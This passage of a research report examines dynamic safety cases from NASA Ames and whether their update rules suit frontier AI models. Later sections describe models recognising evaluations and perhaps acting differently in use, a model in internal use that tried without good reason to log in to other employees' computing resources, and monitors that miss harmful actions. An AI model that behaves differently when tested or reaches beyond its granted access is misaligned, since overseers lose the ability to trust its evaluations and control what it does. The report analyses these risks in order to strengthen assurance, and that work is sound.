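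The indicator for perception failover has a smaller mismatch. It allows two failures in ten operations, a success rate of 0.8, but Denney and Pai derive it from a range that begins at 0.825, one standard deviation above the original mean. Meeting that bound takes nine successes in ten.

### Whether a sound argument should need updating

A safety argument can be valid at approval and need updating later, for example because an assumption about traffic density is no longer true two years on. A component that continues to learn or adapt in operation can also invalidate a case that the regulator has already accepted. Denney and colleagues record an objection from the traditional view of assurance that an argument was invalid to begin with if engineers have to update it after the system enters operation, which is right when the engineers overlooked a hazard.

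A safety case would no longer restrain operators if they could rewrite it to fit whatever they were doing. Denney and Pai's method guards against this in two ways. The approved baseline stays fixed while the estimates of current risk change, and engineers keep counting violations of a barrier's original requirement after operators relax the barrier. Without that count, the relaxed failover might have shown no failures.

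### Rare events and small samples

Harmful outcomes in aviation are too rare to reveal a change in risk quickly. Even at 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, an operator would have a 79% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000. Denney and Pai acknowledge the concern about using numbers for rare events, but say that a relative measure such as the risk ratio is a step towards avoiding it, because it measures how much risk has changed, not its exact level. They also track barriers, which fail much more often than accidents occur.

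Barrier data can also be sparse. If the failover's integrity were still 0.75, about 22% of sets of ten operations would include four or more failures. The drop from 0.75 to 0.714 is only about half a standard deviation, so it could easily be due to chance. The indicator is also unreliable with so few operations, since an unchanged barrier would fail it nearly half the time, and one whose integrity had fallen to 0.6 would pass it about one time in six.

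Pooling the data causes a different problem. The 32 tests took place before operators relaxed the failover, so they measured a version of the barrier that no longer exists. The ten new operations alone suggest an integrity of 0.6. The more tests engineers ran before deployment, the longer the pooled average would take to show a change. Denney and Pai accept that engineers must recheck the statistical assumptions as data accumulate. They had not yet explored conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious method. Their prototype also carried only the average values through the calculation, so the result doesn't show the uncertainty.

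### Doubts about numerical confidence

The 2015 proposal depends on computing confidence in claims, an idea that has had strong critics within NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 techniques, including one by Denney, Pai and Habli. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then looked for a similar case in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the 12, including Denney, Pai and Habli's. Only two of the techniques had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone should recommend them as part of the basis for deciding whether to put critical systems into service.

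In Denney, Pai and Habli's technique, analysts rate sources of uncertainty on a five-point scale, and the ratings are combined by weighted average. In one example, confidence in a computation is the average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. A strong proof can therefore compensate for a doubtful specification, even though a proof of the wrong requirement is worth little.

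The later work on TaxiNet partly avoids this criticism, because barrier integrity is a frequency that engineers can check against recorded failures, whereas a rating of confidence in an argument is an opinion. The 2023 slides also describe the goal as "insight, not numbers", but they include a rule that operators stop when a calculated probability exceeds a target, so the numbers still have to be good enough to support that decision.

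Diemert interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively, and only two had used one on a real system. One participant said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number." Others worried that the methods lose information or that a regulator would not accept the results. Diemert recruited the participants through professional contacts, and 11 of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never used them. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners are reluctant to adopt the methods, but weaker evidence that the methods fail.

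Diemert adds that many readers take a confidence of 0.96 in a safety claim to mean that the system will fail four times in 100, when it actually expresses an expert's degree of belief. It is also unclear whether a rise from 0.87 to 0.89 should change anyone's decision. Diemert's alternative method, Certus, uses verbal levels such as "very high" belief and lets engineers lower the level when a safety indicator crosses a threshold. This avoids false precision, although someone still has to choose the threshold.

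### Implementation and use

By 2024 AdvoCATE had a preliminary implementation of the indicators. It could import data in real time from simulations or sensors, calculate metrics over several missions, and show in green or red whether each indicator met its threshold. Denney and Pai still had to work out how to change indicators over time and how the tool would fit into the safety management systems that aviation organisations already use.

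As a demonstration, other researchers at Ames have connected AdvoCATE to Troupe, a fleet of small research rovers that map their surroundings together. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, begins with the hazard that a rover misjudges its own position and hits an obstacle or gets stuck. Their bow tie includes two controls meant to stop large sensor errors from corrupting the position estimate, and they initially estimated that each would catch 99% of those errors. They wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English that a NASA tool called FRET converts into logic. One requires the position signal to recover within a second of becoming critically poor. Other tools turn such requirements into monitors that run on the rover and send their results to the ground control software, so operators can compare the controls'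 performance with the original estimate.

Researchers outside NASA have taken up the idea. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines dynamic safety cases with modular ones, so that the case can change when systems reconfigure themselves. Diemert describes several other projects. AC-ROS checks during operation whether a robot's conditions still match its assurance case, and triggers an adaptation if they do not. ENTRUST, which Habli helped develop, leaves gaps in the argument to be filled with evidence that the system generates each time it changes its configuration. For safe.trAIn, a rail control system that uses AI, researchers regularly update the case with test results and use safety indicators to check claims about the transparency of an AI model.

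These projects show that engineers can build the links between data and argument, but experience of relying on them in service is limited. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, found that practical applications "remain scarce". They examine how safety standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, shape the structure and content of the safety case. They also identify indicators that engineers can extract from the case and use during operation, and propose using a digital twin, a simulation linked to the real robot, to reduce the uncertainty in the case.

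## What carries over to safety cases for advanced AI

Researchers and developers, some of whom knew the work from Ames, took up safety cases for frontier AI models in 2024. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and they have a wider range of uses than TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway. The same model may write software for one user and answer medical questions for the next.

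### Documented links

The clearest link is Habli, who co-wrote both the 2015 paper on dynamic safety cases and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Feakins, Habli and Morgan cite the 2015 paper when they object to turning safety arguments for AI into fixed standards, writing that standards are static whereas safety cases are dynamic. They use only this general idea, not the earlier paper's update rules or its calculation of confidence.

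*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Denney as an example of work on AI in aviation. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument is a GSN argument that connects claims about a general-purpose model to claims about the system and society around it. It builds mainly on patterns from York.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2011 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli on measuring confidence. Buhl and colleagues' advice on updating a safety case after deployment closely resembles the Ames proposal, but they take it from Kelly and from Koopman, who writes about self-driving cars. The three papers show that ideas from Ames reached the debate about frontier AI. They are not evidence that any frontier developer uses AdvoCATE or its risk calculations.

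### The 2024 proposal

Buhl and colleagues wrote when few people knew clearly what a frontier AI safety case would contain. In their sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and much of the evidence comes from tests of dangerous capabilities. They expected this "inability" argument to fail eventually as models improved. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards work or that the model can be trusted, and nobody had well-established methods to support either claim.

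The sketch also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. After deployment, developers should compare their estimates with what happens in use. In the form of the Ames update rules, two pieces of this advice look like this:

```
IF   further training exceeds 10% of the original training computation
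THEN prepare a new safety case

IF   the model refuses fewer harmful requests than the safety case estimates
THEN review the claims that rely on refusals
```

Buhl and colleagues left open when and how developers should make such updates. They called for research on the question and suggested looking to software and autonomous vehicles for lessons. The dynamic safety case, proposed nine years earlier, was an attempt to answer the same question for narrower systems.

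### Current practice

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order.

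Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The comparison with aviation is a point of similarity with the Ames work.

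Writing safety documentation during training partly answers a criticism by Feakins and colleagues, who object that most frontier proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the case. They also criticise a published template for giving evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack without an argument connecting the two. AdvoCATE's structural checks would not have caught this, since they allow evidence directly beneath a goal. A reviewer would have to notice that the claim is too broad for the evidence.

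Other developers have made narrower commitments. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, quotes Anthropic's plan to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Google DeepMind planned to have its governance councils review the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

The UK has supported the method more directly than any other government. Its AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches. Elsewhere, new rules require developers to document how they manage severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*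 covers the company's released models and any internal models that might circumvent oversight.

### Five conditions for the transfer

Feakins and colleagues point out that the success of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if some of the techniques carry over. The Ames method of updating a safety case works best under five conditions, and a general-purpose model meets them less well than a taxiing aircraft does:

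| Condition | Taxiing aircraft | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating context | A runway, with stated speeds, weather and light | Open-ended use by many people |
| Known hazards | Mainly leaving the runway | No agreed list |
| Barriers whose failures can be counted | Sensors record the aircraft's position | Some failures leave no obvious trace |
| Tests representative of use | Engineers can reproduce the operating conditions | The model may recognise a test |
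| Someone with authority to stop the system | The operator can stop the aircraft | The developer can stop its own copies |

Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a model in open-ended use. They suggest developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead. Habli and colleagues argue for considering the whole system, because a model does not cause harm on its own. For example, a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous when someone with hostile intent and the necessary resources can use it. Considering the whole system suits a hospital that installs a diagnostic tool, but it is less useful to a company that releases a model to the public, because the company can't know most of the systems its customers will build.

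The list of hazards is also harder to complete. AdvoCATE's hazard tables have no row for a capability that nobody expected. Feakins and colleagues add that developers disagree about what counts as a hazard. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model with a badly specified goal might do minor harm in one setting and catastrophic harm in another, and it is unclear at what point the flaw should enter the safety case.

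Extreme hazards also make risk harder to calculate. Denney and Pai multiply the probability of an outcome by its severity, but Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk, and the calculation can't show whether an extra barrier is worthwhile. Developers can avoid this by setting a limit on the probability alone, as Buhl and colleagues do. But if the only evidence were the absence of a catastrophe, it would take about 30 million years to confirm a limit of one in ten million per year with 95% confidence.

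Developers therefore have to measure barriers, as Denney and Pai do for taxiing. Here the transfer is more promising, because the share of harmful requests that a model refuses is much like barrier integrity. In July 2026 OpenAI described a more direct test, which it ran after a model in internal use had taken misaligned actions that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing resources.

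The replay shows that developers can count some barrier failures. But it covered only types of misbehaviour that someone had already noticed, so the result may overstate how well the monitoring catches new ones. An aircraft's recorded position reveals when perception failover fails on a runway, but if a monitor misses a harmful action by a model, the developer may never find out unless a second check catches it. The Bayesian update for taxiing also treats each operation as a separate trial, but model failures can be linked. Once one user finds a prompt that defeats a model's refusals, others can copy it, so ten failures may have a single cause.

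### When a model recognises a test

The Bayesian update starts from test results, which are useful only if the system behaves much the same in tests as in service. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI systems might change their behaviour to pass evaluations. Developers have since reported signs that models can tell when they are being evaluated. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more such signs. Recognising a test does not prove that a model would behave worse in service, but it gives developers a reason to doubt that its failure rate would be the same there as in tests.

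Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tests and then in 10 of its first 100 real tasks. If the developer pools the data as Denney and Pai do, the tests hide most of the problem:

```
Failure rate in tests:   10 / 1,000 = 1%
Failure rate in use:     10 / 100 = 10%
Pooled estimate:         (10 + 10) / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 1.8%
```

If the model kept failing in a tenth of real tasks, the pooled estimate would reach 5% only after 800 of them. With 10,000 tests and the same 1% failure rate in testing, the pooled estimate after 100 real tasks would be only 1.1%. Extra tests reduce errors due to chance, but not errors caused by the model behaving differently when tested.

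The developer could give the tests less weight. If ten tests counted as much as one real task, the estimate would be 11/200, or 5.5%. But someone has to choose the weight, and the test results alone can't show what it should be. The developer could also replay situations from real use, as OpenAI did, because a model may find them harder to distinguish from ordinary work. But replaying them still requires a period of real use in which the model can do harm.

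### Who can stop the system

OpenAI's 35-second limit is the kind of measurable requirement a safety case needs. Whether it is short enough depends on what a model could do in that time. The limit applies to research jobs that OpenAI runs itself, but if a developer lets the public download a model, it has no way to stop the copies.

Authority matters as much as the technical means. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration could refuse permission for the Arctic drone flights, and it had no commercial interest in the outcome. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including the evaluators Apollo Research and METR,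 would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Such assessors can find faults that the developer has missed, but finding a fault does not by itself give them the power to stop a release.

### The case for a partial safety case

A safety case can be useful before a system meets all five conditions. Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit argument makes it easier for developers and outsiders to find weaknesses in a risk assessment, and that developers will improve the method only by writing safety cases. An engineer who has to state the assumption that "the model behaves the same in tests as in use" gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. The engineer can then state what would reopen that assumption, such as a failure in use that the tests had missed.

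Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern resembles the older worry about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. But a developer under pressure to release a model may not follow the method properly. Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases until the methods are more robust. On that advice, a partial case can justify delaying a release or adding a safeguard, but it is weak grounds for declaring a model safe.

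Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) note in *Defeater Cards* that continuous assurance depends on review triggers that someone has specified in advance, so it can miss changes in context. They propose a standard record for each defeater, meaning anything that could undermine a claim. For the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, one defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up. The card lists who raised the objection, which assumptions it rests on, what risk remains, and when to review the objection again. They derived the format from 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but have not yet studied whether it helps other engineers. A frontier developer could use such a card for an objection it can't yet answer, such as doubt about whether the tests are representative.

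### Language models as authors and reviewers

AdvoCATE relies on patterns that people have written, but a language model can write the claims and reasoning itself, which would save more work. Odu, Belle and Wang studied this for a self-driving system in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025). In the nuclear industry, Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a case study in which generative AI helped draft a chapter of a safety analysis. The laboratory hoped to save time and keep the document consistent with a changing design.

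Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, not Ames, have looked at the idea more sceptically. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) set out to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz". Graydon had earlier reviewed the techniques for quantifying confidence. According to Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, their NASA report advised caution, mainly because language models produce plausible text that need not be true.

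That concern is serious for safety arguments. An engineer could trace the wrong requirement number in the Swift's argument back to a table, but if a language model cited a short-circuit analysis that does not exist, the argument would still pass every structural check. Graydon and Lehman's work is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who sells such a tool. But they examined proposals that existed by early 2025, so their work is weaker evidence about the error rates of models released since then.

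Using a language model as a critic is less risky, provided that people still review the argument themselves. A false objection wastes some of an engineer's time, whereas a false claim in the argument could help an unsafe system win approval. Gohar and colleagues cite several projects in which models look for defeaters and people judge the results. However, reviewers may take a short list of objections as a sign that the argument is sound. A frontier AI developer may also ask one of its own models to review the safety case for another. Two models with similar training may miss the same faults, so the developer would need separate evidence that the reviewing model can find the important ones.
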